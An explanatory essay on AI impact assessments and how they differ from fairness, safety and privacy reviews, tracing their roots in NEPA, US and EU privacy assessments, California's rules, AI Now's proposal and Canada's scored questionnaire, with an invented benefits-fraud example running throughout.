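# Impact assessments for AI systems and how they differ from fairness, safety and privacy reviews

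## What an impact assessment is, and what the other reviews are

An AI impact assessment is a documented procedure in which an organisation works out how a particular use of artificial intelligence will affect people and society, plans how to reduce the harm, and decides whether to go ahead. Government agencies and companies normally complete one before they start using the system. The assessment overlaps with fairness reviews, which compare how a system treats different demographic groups; safety reviews, which look for dangerous failures and capabilities; and privacy reviews, which trace how the system uses personal data.

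Definitions of an impact assessment mostly agree. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the British Standards Institution's edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 42005, defines it as a "formal, documented process" by which an organisation that develops, provides or uses AI considers the impacts on individuals, groups and societies. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) defines it more briefly as identifying the potential benefits, the risks and the mitigations that go with them.

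Neither definition mentions a decision, although the standard has a clause on approval. The wider profession treats the decision as a central part of impact assessment. In *What Is Impact Assessment?* (2009), the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), a professional body founded in 1980, describes the practice as both a technical tool for analysing consequences and a legal and institutional procedure tied to making a decision.

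### An invented case

In an invented example, an agency handles 100,000 benefit claims a year. A model flags 5,000 of them for fraud investigation, and the agency withholds payment on those claims for six weeks. Of the flagged claims, 1,000 prove fraudulent. The other 4,000 come from honest claimants, who go unpaid for those six weeks.

The claimants belong to two demographic groups. The model flags 1,600 of the 20,000 claims from Group X and 3,400 of the 80,000 claims from Group Y.

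### Model, system and use

It matters whether an assessor is assessing a model or a whole system. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), from the US Office of Management and Budget, defines a model as a component of an information system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. The European Union's AI Act similarly treats a model as only part of a system. According to its recital on models, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. The Act's legal definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describes a system as operating with some degree of autonomy and inferring from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

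A use is what somebody does with the system, in some setting, for some purpose. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) starts from intended uses and gives the example of a system that identifies people by their faces. One customer might install it to control entry to an office, and another to greet people by name in a bank lobby. The capability is the same, but a mistake at the office locks someone out of work, while a mistake in the lobby is merely embarrassing.

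In the benefits case, the model is the software that flags claims. The system includes the model and whatever feeds it claim records and shows its flags to staff. The use is the agency's practice of stopping payment on flagged claims while it investigates. If the agency instead used the same 5,000 flags from the same model only to choose which claims to audit after paying them, the model's errors would be identical, but nobody would go six weeks without money.

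People sometimes confuse the terms "AI model" and "AI system", and this has legal consequences. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) examines the terms partly because regulatory frameworks such as the AI Act try to assign different duties to model providers and system providers. The word "model" is itself awkward, because it is not obvious that a large language model is a model *of* anything.

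The law also separates the organisation that makes a system from the one that uses it. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator, reproduces the AI Act's definitions on its website. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If the benefits agency bought its fraud model as part of a finished system from a software company, the company would be the provider and the agency the deployer. If the agency built the system itself and put it into service under its own name, it would be both.

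When two organisations are involved, neither is likely to see everything. The software company knows what data went into the model and how well it did in testing, but may not know that the agency using it stops payment for six weeks. The agency knows this, but may know little about the data. Some information does pass between them in the "instructions for use", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines as the information from which a deployer learns a system's intended purpose and proper use.

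### The usual steps

Impact assessments have no single agreed procedure, but they do have a common one. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) collected 181 documents up to September 2021, excluded those that gave no practical instructions for assessing AI, and built a generic model from the remaining 38. The collection is now old, but most of the model's steps also appear in the contents of ISO/IEC 42005 and in Vought's memorandum. Stahl and colleagues caution that organisations may skip, add or reorder steps.

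The process starts with screening, or deciding whether this use needs an assessment. Someone takes charge and asks whether the system will have any social impact. In the generic model, the work can stop there if the system only improves an existing process and has no new consequences for society. A rule can also settle in advance whether an assessment is needed. US federal agencies must assess "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Vought listed detecting fraud in government services among the purposes presumed to qualify, so a federal agency using the invented fraud model would start by presuming that the model needs an assessment.

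The assessment then describes the use and its purpose. Microsoft asks its teams what problem the system solves, how people solve that problem now, and what evidence would show that the system does it better. It also asks what the outputs are supposed to represent. Microsoft gives the example of a system that detects smiles. A smile is visible on a face, but emotion is an internal state, so detecting a smile is not the same as detecting happiness. The benefits agency would have to explain what a flag represents. If the model learned from old investigations, a flag might mean only that a claim resembles the ones investigators used to pick, not that it is fraudulent.

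The team then identifies the people affected, who will usually outnumber those who operate the system. Microsoft separates direct stakeholders, who include the people the system makes predictions about, from indirect stakeholders, who never interact with it but are affected by it. For the agency, the direct stakeholders would include claimants and fraud investigators. The indirect ones would include claimants' children, and perhaps landlords who do not get their rent. As well as identifying these groups, Stahl and colleagues call for finding representatives who can legitimately speak for each one and consulting them through all the later steps.

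Predicting the benefits and harms is the hard part. The agency's assessor would weigh the 1,000 frauds against what six weeks without payment does to an honest household, which could include missed rent, debt and perhaps eviction. But IAIA defines an impact as the difference between what would happen with an action and what would happen without it, so the count of 4,000 honest claimants does not yet measure the model's impact. Presumably the agency looked for fraud before it had a model and delayed payments to some honest people then too. The assessor needs to know how many, and the facts of the case do not include that number.

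Sometimes a proper comparison is possible. Stahl and colleagues cite Berk's 2017 study of a parole board that had begun to use machine-learning forecasts. Berk asked whether the forecasts changed the proportion or kinds of inmates the board released, and how they affected later arrests. Because the forecasts came into use gradually, Berk could split a large set of parole cases into a treatment group and a comparison group.

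An assessor writing before launch has nothing like that to work with. Stahl and colleagues accept this, and argue that the aim is more to get an organisation thinking about consequences than to predict them precisely. That seems realistic, though it is much less demanding than IAIA's definition.

Assessors choose mitigations to address the harms they have identified. Some are technical, such as removing bias from training data. Others change the organisation around the system, such as training staff, giving someone the power to intervene, or providing a way to seek redress. In the benefits case, the most obvious fixes don't involve changing the model. The agency could keep paying until an investigator had opened the file, or it could cut the six weeks to one.

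Somebody else should then review the result. Vought's memorandum calls for a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system, and whose comments go to the official who will accept the risk. This reviewer still works for the agency, however. Some of the documents in the 2023 review raise the concern that an organisation assessing its own system has a conflict of interest, and some give at least part of the work to an outside body.

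A signed decision follows the review. In the US federal procedure this is risk acceptance, in which a named person signs to accept the remaining risks. The timing matters as much as the signature. IAIA's *Impact Assessment* places the whole exercise in the period when a proposal can still be modified or even abandoned. An agency that has already bought the model, trained its staff and begun stopping payments can still write a document with the right headings, but it has much less left to decide. IAIA's 2009 paper also says that issuing a report only to satisfy the law is not an effective way to practise impact assessment.

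The work continues after the assessment is signed, because systems and their surroundings change. Stahl and colleagues recommend that the organisation monitor the system until it withdraws it from service, and reopen the assessment when the technology or the law changes or when something unexpected happens. Vought's definition of a "significant modification" covers changes in the context or purpose of a use as well as changes to the software. If the benefits agency extended its payment stop from six weeks to ten, it would have good reason to reopen the assessment, even if the model had not changed.

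### Fairness, safety and privacy reviews

An impact assessment also includes fairness, safety and privacy. BSI mentions all three in its description of the harms and benefits that ISO/IEC 42005 addresses, and Microsoft's guide covers each. A dedicated review examines one of these subjects in more depth, with its own kind of evidence.

A fairness review examines whether a system treats or serves demographic groups differently. The reviewer usually compares statistics on the system's outputs, and where possible its errors, for each group. Microsoft distinguishes between systems that work less well for some groups, systems that allocate resources or opportunities differently between groups, and systems whose outputs stereotype, demean or erase groups. Its hospital example shows how a system can allocate resources differently without anyone intending it. Patients on low incomes may have a history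 of short stays because they could not afford longer ones, and a model trained on that history may predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill. In the benefits case, a fairness reviewer would compare the 1,600 flags among Group X's 20,000 claims with the 3,400 among Group Y's 80,000. The reviewer would also want to know how many of the flagged claimants in each group were honest, which cannot be worked out from the totals.

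A safety review examines whether a system or model fails dangerously, or has capabilities that could cause serious harm. The evidence comes from tests, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, and from records of failures in operation. Microsoft's safety prompts cover predictable errors, sudden outages, and the gradual loss of accuracy as real conditions come to differ from the training data. Stahl and colleagues found that assessments used "safety" for harm to humans from AI systems and "security" for vulnerabilities in the systems themselves, and that fewer assessments had a dedicated discussion of either than dealt with human rights, ethics or privacy. A safety reviewer at the benefits agency would check what happens when the model receives corrupted records or a faulty update flags half the claims in one morning, and whether anyone could switch the model off without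 halting payments.

A privacy review covers how an organisation collects, uses, shares and protects personal data. The reviewer works mainly from records of what data the organisation holds, where it came from, who can see it, how long it is kept and what legal grounds there are for using it. Organisations often run this review as a separate procedure. Microsoft's guide has pages of prompts on fairness and safety but none of its own on privacy, and refers the team to the company's privacy standard instead. Vought told agencies to document effects on the public's privacy in their AI impact assessments, but to refer to existing privacy impact assessments where relevant. For the benefits agency, a privacy reviewer would ask which records the model uses and whether claimants provided them for that purpose. The reviewer would also ask who can see that a claim was flagged, and whether the flag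 stays on a claimant's file after an investigation clears them.

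## 1970 to 2018: environmental and privacy assessments as models

Most of the procedure for assessing AI predates the technology. Its outline comes from American environmental law, and privacy laws later adapted it to computer systems and personal data.

### The National Environmental Policy Act

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took effect on 1 January 1970. It requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it takes a "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the quality of the human environment. An action can be something the agency does itself, such as building a dam, or a permit that lets a private company build on public land. An agency that is unsure whether the effects will be significant can write a shorter environmental assessment first, and stop there if it finds no significant effects.

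The statement has to cover the proposal's effects, including unavoidable ones, and alternatives to the proposal. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations that made the alternatives the central part of the statement and required agencies to include the option of doing nothing. An agency that has to compare its plan with alternatives must explain why it rejected a less harmful one. If it studied only its own plan, it could decide that the harm was tolerable and stop there. The invented benefits agency would have to compare its six-week payment stop with, for example, paying flagged claims while it investigates them, auditing claims at random, or keeping the process it used before it had a model.

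The regulations also required agencies to publish a draft, allow at least 45 days for public comment, and respond to the comments in the final version. The council withdrew its regulations in 2025 and left agencies to set their own procedures, but the act itself requires agencies to consider alternatives.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court considered what an agency must do with all this information. A company had applied to the US Forest Service for a permit to build a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The permit counted as a major federal action, so the Forest Service prepared a statement. The resort threatened air quality and a large herd of mule deer outside the site, and the statement mostly recommended general steps to reduce these effects, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case. Local groups sued.

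An appeals court sided with the groups. It required a complete plan for reducing the harm and a "worst case analysis" of what might happen to the deer. The council had once required such analyses when important information was missing. A statement on a proposed oil port might analyse what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo. Agencies resented the time and expense, and in 1986 the council replaced the rule with a requirement to analyse the uncertainty using generally accepted research methods.

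The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court on both points. An agency must discuss how it could reduce the harm, but it need not have a finished plan or analyse the worst case. The justices reasoned that NEPA prescribes a process and not an outcome. In their view, if the Forest Service had followed the procedure, it could lawfully have approved the ski resort even if it expected the whole deer herd to be lost. The developers abandoned the resort in 1995, for what HistoryLink, an online encyclopaedia of Washington State history, describes as financial and logistical reasons.

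Lawyers disagreed about how much force the Supreme Court's rulings had left the act. Rossmann (1990), in *NEPA*, complained that in twenty years the Court had never written to expand the act's application. He was answering Professor Mandelker, who thought the same rulings proved the act was still effective. Mandelker's view has some support. In the Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, even the government's lawyer, Charles Fried, accepted that agencies must take a "hard look" at the effects, with public participation. But a duty of this kind depends heavily on outsiders, because an agency can accurately describe a harm and still cause it if nobody reads the statement or those who do have no way to object.

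### The US privacy impact assessment

Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 applied a similar idea to US agencies' handling of personal information. An agency must complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before it develops or buys information technology that collects, maintains or disseminates information about identifiable people. It must also complete one before it starts using such technology to collect identifiable information from ten or more members of the public. Unlike the duty under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), this duty does not depend on how serious the effects are likely to be.

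A privacy impact assessment (PIA) under Section 208 of the E-Government Act must state what information the agency will collect, why, how it intends to use the information and with whom it will share it. It also covers what notice and chance to consent people will get, how the agency will secure the information, and whether it is creating a "system of records", a set of files from which staff can retrieve information by a person's name or number. The chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the PIA, and the agency then publishes it if practicable. Section 208 does not require the agency to compare alternatives or to invite comments before it decides.

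If the benefits agency were federal, it would need a PIA for its fraud model. Suppose it collected every record lawfully, told claimants how it would use their records, shared them with nobody and kept them secure. Its PIA would be in order, but 4,000 honest claimants would still go six weeks without money. The PIA might well mention the payment stop under intended use, but section 208's list doesn't require anyone to find out how the stop affects the people who don't get paid. US federal AI policy treats the PIA as only one input to an AI impact assessment.

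### The European data protection impact assessment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, goes further. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it begins any processing of personal data that is likely to result in a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms". An organisation must always carry one out if it uses automated means to evaluate people systematically and extensively, and bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the results. A DPIA is also always required for large-scale use of especially sensitive data, such as health records, and for large-scale monitoring of public places.

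A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, and assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes. It must also assess the risks to data subjects (the people whose data the organisation uses) and set out measures to address those risks. Where appropriate, the organisation seeks the views of data subjects or their representatives.

The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If the controller has a data protection officer, it must ask for the officer's advice, but the controller makes the decision. Public authorities generally have to appoint an officer and may not instruct them on how to do the job.

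Under Article 36, the controller must also consult the data protection authority before processing starts if the DPIA shows that the risk would still be high after the planned measures. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more in complex cases. It can also prohibit the processing, a power that NEPA does not give regulators over the projects it covers.

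### How far a privacy review reaches

A privacy review starts with how personal data is processed, while an impact assessment starts with how a system is used and the effects of that use. The US privacy impact assessment is a good example of this difference, because the harm to the 4,000 claimants would occur even if the agency handled their data perfectly.

The DPIA fits it much less well. Article 35 of the GDPR refers to rights and freedoms in general, and the regulation's explanatory recitals list discrimination and financial loss among the harms that processing can cause. In 2017 the EU's data protection regulators advised that "rights and freedoms" mainly concerns privacy and data protection but may also involve other rights, including the prohibition of discrimination. On this reading, a well-made DPIA already covers what an AI impact assessment is supposed to add.

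In the benefits case this is largely true. The agency evaluates people automatically and stops their payments based on the result, so it would need a DPIA. To show that the processing was proportionate, it would have to explain why it withholds payment on 5,000 claims when four in five of those claimants are honest. The risks to claimants would include missed rent and, if the model treated Group X unfairly, discrimination. The agency would have to set out measures against both. A good assessor could identify all of these points from Article 35 alone.

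An organisation that processes no personal data has no duty to carry out a DPIA, however much its system affects people. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of predictive policing tools that forecast crime by location instead of profiling individuals. The benefits agency could similarly rank neighbourhoods by aggregate fraud figures and send investigators to those with the highest.

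A DPIA can also miss people whose data the agency doesn't hold. The test for whether a DPIA is needed refers to risks to "natural persons", which could be anybody, but the DPIA itself only has to assess risks to data subjects. A landlord who doesn't get the rent may not be a data subject, and somebody who hears about the payment stops and never applies for a benefit they are entitled to is not one. An impact assessment should cover both people. It should also examine how much fraud the model catches that investigators would otherwise have missed, which the necessity test in a DPIA covers only in part.

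So the legal gap between a DPIA and an AI impact assessment is real but fairly narrow. The gap in practice looks wider.

### How professionals carry them out

*The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on practice. Between February and April 2025, the researchers interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries, including lawyers, consultants, engineers and data protection officers. They asked about DPIAs and PIAs, using "PIA" more loosely than the American statute does because many companies carry out voluntary reviews under that name. They recruited participants through their professional networks and then through interviewees' contacts. Nineteen of the 26 worked in Europe, and the researchers do not present the group as representative, so their counts are better evidence of which practices exist than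 of how common they are.

The professionals disagreed about what they were assessing. A Dutch privacy adviser said that a DPIA should protect fundamental rights broadly, while several others described PIAs as a way of managing the organisation's own risk. Twenty-three of the 26 raised organisational or cultural problems, and one of the main ones was that assessments concentrated on risks to the organisation instead of to data subjects. Article 35 may be worded broadly enough to cover unpaid rent, but the benefits agency's assessor will still leave it out if they are thinking about fines and leaks.

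The assessor is also unlikely to hear about it from claimants. Of the 21 participants who discussed involving data subjects, eleven said it happened rarely or never, and five said they did it. One said clients saw no reason to include data subjects. Another cited the expense, because a company might have millions of them.

Several participants said that organisations mostly carry out the assessment as an afterthought, although the GDPR requires it before processing begins. An American consultant warned that screening can also fail, because a team asked whether its project uses personal data can simply answer no and so avoid a full assessment. The consultant thought it better to ask about names, biometric data and other specific categories, which are harder to overlook.

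The participants had no common method. Fourteen had developed their own, and twelve had no explicit criterion for deciding whether a finished assessment was good enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, has since introduced a template, though Wairimu and colleagues doubt that it will remove differences in how people judge risk. Only three participants discussed consulting the regulator, and seven complained of weak enforcement.

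After a DPIA was finished, some participants checked whether the organisation had put the agreed measures in place, while others had no way to check. Of the 21 who discussed publication, ten said DPIAs stay unpublished and five said they published theirs. One consultant said clients set a finished DPIA aside and eventually forget it.

Fifteen participants did describe benefits to data subjects, mostly because their assessments had identified risks and led to measures against them. Two said they would stop an activity altogether if the risk was too high. The participants were describing their own work, and the researchers did not check the accounts against the documents. Even so, professionals have little obvious reason to exaggerate how often their assessments come late or go unread.

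### California's risk assessments

California has extended privacy assessments to some automated decisions by businesses. The *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for the new duties. A covered business must assess certain risky kinds of processing before it starts them, submit information about its assessments to the state, and hand over the full reports on demand. The California Privacy Protection Agency's announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), gives 1 April 2028 as the deadline for the first submissions. Each submission consists of a summary and an attestation that the business completed the required assessments.

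The regulations require an assessment when a business uses automated technology to make a "significant decision" about someone, such as whether to lend them money or hire them. CPPA reasoned that this use presents a significant risk to consumers' privacy. It views harm to privacy broadly, and the regulations' examples include discrimination and economic loss.

The scope is narrower than the reasoning suggests. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules cover the technology only if the business uses its output to make the decision without human involvement. A human is involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves every flag without reading the file would not count as involved. The rules also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, and they do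 not cover decisions about public benefits. Colorado's new law on automated decisions does cover public benefits, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. On the same day, California businesses must start meeting separate duties on notices, opt-outs and access to information.

California's risk assessment duties remain in force as of December 2026. CPPA's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026), for a November board meeting, listed the section on submitting assessments among several that the agency might amend. On 4 December the agency, now called CalPrivacy (2026), opened a formal rulemaking mainly about opt-out signals, the browser settings that tell websites not to sell or share a person's data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

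### AI Now's proposal for public agencies

An earlier proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, covered only government agencies, which California's rules leave out. The idea first appeared in the institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), a short piece for a task force that New York City was about to set up. Reisman and colleagues published the full version in April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply.

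Under their proposal, an agency would start by publishing its own definition of an "automated decision system". The definition would need to be narrow enough to exclude spell-checkers but broad enough to include software that assigns children to schools. The agency would then disclose each system it had or planned to acquire, assess the likely effects on different communities, and explain how outside researchers could examine the system once it was in use. The public would comment on all of this. Anyone who thought the assessment inadequate could complain to an oversight body, or go to court if the agency refused to fix it. The agency would repeat the process on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

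Much of this comes from NEPA. The assessment takes place before the agency commits itself, the public can comment, and a plain summary accompanies the technical detail. Reisman and colleagues noted that the process had a reputation for making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and for informing the public, though they did not think impact statements had solved environmental problems. They also knew of failures, such as a highway plan in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose environmental assessment had not anticipated that the road would further segregate residents of a historically Black neighbourhood. The residents won a settlement over the plan.

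The privacy models contributed less. Like a PIA, AI Now's assessment fits into an agency's process for buying technology. But AI Now wanted to cover systems however an agency got them, because the company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. AI Now took a possible starting point for defining automated systems from the GDPR, whose DPIA also offered a precedent for assessing systems that evaluate people. Reisman and colleagues objected that DPIAs are not shared with the public and give outside researchers and affected individuals no role. But they somewhat overstated the regulator's role, writing that a controller must consult it whenever a system is high risk. Article 36 requires this only when the risk would remain high after mitigation.

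AI Now did not make NEPA's comparison of alternatives one of its main elements. An agency would have to explain why its system would benefit the affected communities overall, but not why it was better than other ways of doing the job. This is a serious omission for the benefits agency, because the easiest way to spare the 4,000 honest claimants is to keep the model and change the payment rule. AI Now's challenge process went further than NEPA. It was supposed to let the public stop a system that failed to benefit the people it affected, whereas after *Methow Valley* a court could only make an agency follow NEPA's procedure.

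The plan also needed outside reviewers. Reisman and colleagues worried that this work would become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, and that auditors inside an agency might have conflicts of interest. They suggested that governments pay outside auditors and fund an independent oversight body like an inspector general's office.

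## From 2019: Canada's scored questionnaire and the dispute over what counts as an impact

Canada's federal government began drafting its own rules in October 2017, a few months before AI Now's proposal, and launched them in March 2019, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses software to make, or help make, a decision about someone. The assessment is a questionnaire, and its score places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines much of what the department must do next.

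### Who completes it, and when

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Canada's tax agency is excluded because of its founding law, and national security systems are exempt. The directive applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older systems that the department has since changed significantly, for example by using them on a different group of people.

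The decision has to be "administrative", meaning it could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Almost any technology can count, even a set of hand-written rules, if it replaces or assists human judgement. Software that enforces a clear legal age limit does not count, because applying the limit takes no judgement. A pilot counts if its outputs affect real people.

Human involvement does not take a system out of scope in Canada, although it can in California. The guide's examples of covered systems include software that estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent and software that recommends approving or denying a benefit. If the invented benefits agency were a Canadian department, it would have to assess its fraud model even if an investigator made every final decision.

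The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page last updated in May 2026, sets out the current procedure. A team should fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the result can still influence the plan. The team fills it in again before launch to check that the answers match the system it built, and the department publishes this second version in English and French. The department must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

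The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another official chosen by the head of the department, is responsible for the assessment. The team must consult the department's lawyers and should consult its privacy office and diversity specialists.

### How the answers become a score

The current form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
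|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the people served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income, equality and the environment, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
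| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy, bias | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the team consulted, when, and what it did with the answers | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **77** |

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

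The distribution of points weakens the link between the score and what happens to people. The data area carries more points than the impact area, although much of it covers what a privacy review would examine anyway. A system with the worst possible answers in the impact area and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is only Level II, while a system with no impact points and the maximum everywhere else would score 69% and reach Level III. No real system would match either case, but a system could reach a high level mainly because of its data, or miss one despite serious effects on people.

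The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells teams that do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions it can make a system appear less risky than it is. If the benefits agency had never found out how its payment stops affect households, it could receive a lower risk score than an agency that had looked and found evictions.

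Mitigation affects the score only once, through an all-or-nothing deduction. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of the 77), 15% is taken off its raw score. Otherwise the raw score stays the same.

If the benefits agency's answers give its model a raw score of 55%, or about 93 points, then with 61 mitigation points the model stays at 55% and Level III. With 62, the score falls to 85% of 55%, or 46.75%, and the model drops to Level II. Any project with a raw score between 51% and just under 59% would drop a level in the same way.

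The agency could earn those 62 points without shortening the six-week payment stop. The mitigation categories include audit trails, recourse, representative data and privacy safeguards. These are worth having, and some would help the 4,000 honest claimants complain, but they mostly improve the process around the payment stop rather than change the stop itself. The agency could also skip consultation and still earn 62 points, since the other mitigation questions are worth 67.

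The discount at least gives a team a reason to add safeguards. A team that scores Level III during design can improve its audit trail or data checks, fill in the form again before launch, and come out at Level II, where oversight is unfortunately lighter.

### What each level requires

The Government of Canada amended the directive in 2021, in 2023 and on 24 June 2025. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024), a draft of the 2025 amendments, proposed the following requirements.

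| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that also points to a published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation published | Also an individual explanation when someone loses or is refused a benefit or service, or faces regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
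| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had the same rules as the draft on peer review and on who makes the final decision. But it required no notice at Level I and no special approval at Levels I and II, so the draft tightened the rules more for the lower levels than for the upper ones.

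A single mitigation point could move the benefits agency from Level III to Level II. At Level III, a person would have to make the final decision, which presumably means approving each of the 5,000 payment stops, since withholding a benefit affects the claimant's interests. At Level II, the model could stop all the payments without anyone reviewing the claims first, though staff would check its quality and could override it. Approval to operate the system would also come from the official in charge of the programme instead of the head of the department. The requirements for peer review and individual explanations would stay the same.

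Projects at Level II and above also need a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects people of different genders, ages, races and abilities. This is the closest thing in the directive to a separate fairness review. Testing for unintended bias is required at every level.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* accepts peer reviewers with experience in studying the social effects of policies, testing data for bias, or building AI systems. The 2024 draft proposed that reviewers examine the assessment and its supporting documents along with the system. Otherwise, a reviewer could approve the system without noticing that the department had scored it too low.

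### What departments have published

Departments were slow to start submitting assessments. An early news report, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cited the Globe and Mail's finding that only one had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself.

The government's AI register, first published in November 2025, gives an idea of how widely departments use AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86% were for internal use. Many of the registered systems may not need an assessment. Some internal ones play no part in decisions about people, but others do, such as a tool that sorts visa applications for officers. So the number of systems in the register doesn't show how many assessments are missing.

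The scores on two published forms are fairly low. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a raw score of 30 points and Level I to a system that helps prioritise work on files for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The form lists no required peer review, Gender-based Analysis Plus or notice. A form from Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), gives a raw score of 52 points and Level II. In both cases the final score equals the raw score, so neither system earned the mitigation discount.

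Such scores are hard to compare over time, and a published score of 52 means little unless the reader knows which version of the form produced it. The Treasury Board team in charge of the assessment calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page listed 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the form has since grown by about a quarter. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) mistakenly gives these numbers of questions as the maximum numbers of points.

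The published forms also explain little. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews, and criticized yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision are very high, for leaving no room to elaborate. It also found little discussion of why the system might produce bad effects. Departments can also withhold important details. IRCC wrote that it might not publish its system's rules, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. This may be justified, since applicants who knew the rules could try to game them, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the assessment of those rules.

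*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single case, software that sorts temporary visa applications by risk. The researchers compared the immigration department's assessment and an outside peer review of the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. They describe the questionnaire as mostly predefined prompts, many of which ask for a yes or no or a point on a scale. The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited impacts, while applicants were trying to work out how decisions were made from one another's experiences.

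Das and colleagues also found that waiting and uncertainty affected applicants in ways the assessment did not adequately capture. The study is weak evidence of how much harm the system does, because people who post on Reddit about their visas are probably more frustrated than the average applicant, and they can't tell which delays the software caused. It is better evidence that a department can complete the form and still leave out something its applicants care about deeply. The benefits agency could easily do the same, because the harm to its honest claimants also comes from waiting.

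### The amendments of 2025 and the deadline in 2026

The Canadian government addressed some of these complaints in June 2025. It says the main changes to the directive are more transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The new questionnaire has more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, and more space to explain impacts and mitigations.

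The 2024 draft shows more clearly what officials had in mind. It proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. This could matter a lot to the benefits agency, because an assessor can only guess beforehand how many honest claimants will miss their rent, but three months of recorded complaints would give the agency some idea. The draft also proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent, and send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat before launch. But it dropped the 2023 requirement that government-owned source code be released unless it was secret or otherwise protected.

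Departments had a year to comply for systems they had developed or bought before the amendments. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, from a consultancy's Button Newsletter, gives the deadline as 24 June 2026.

### Are impacts found or constructed?

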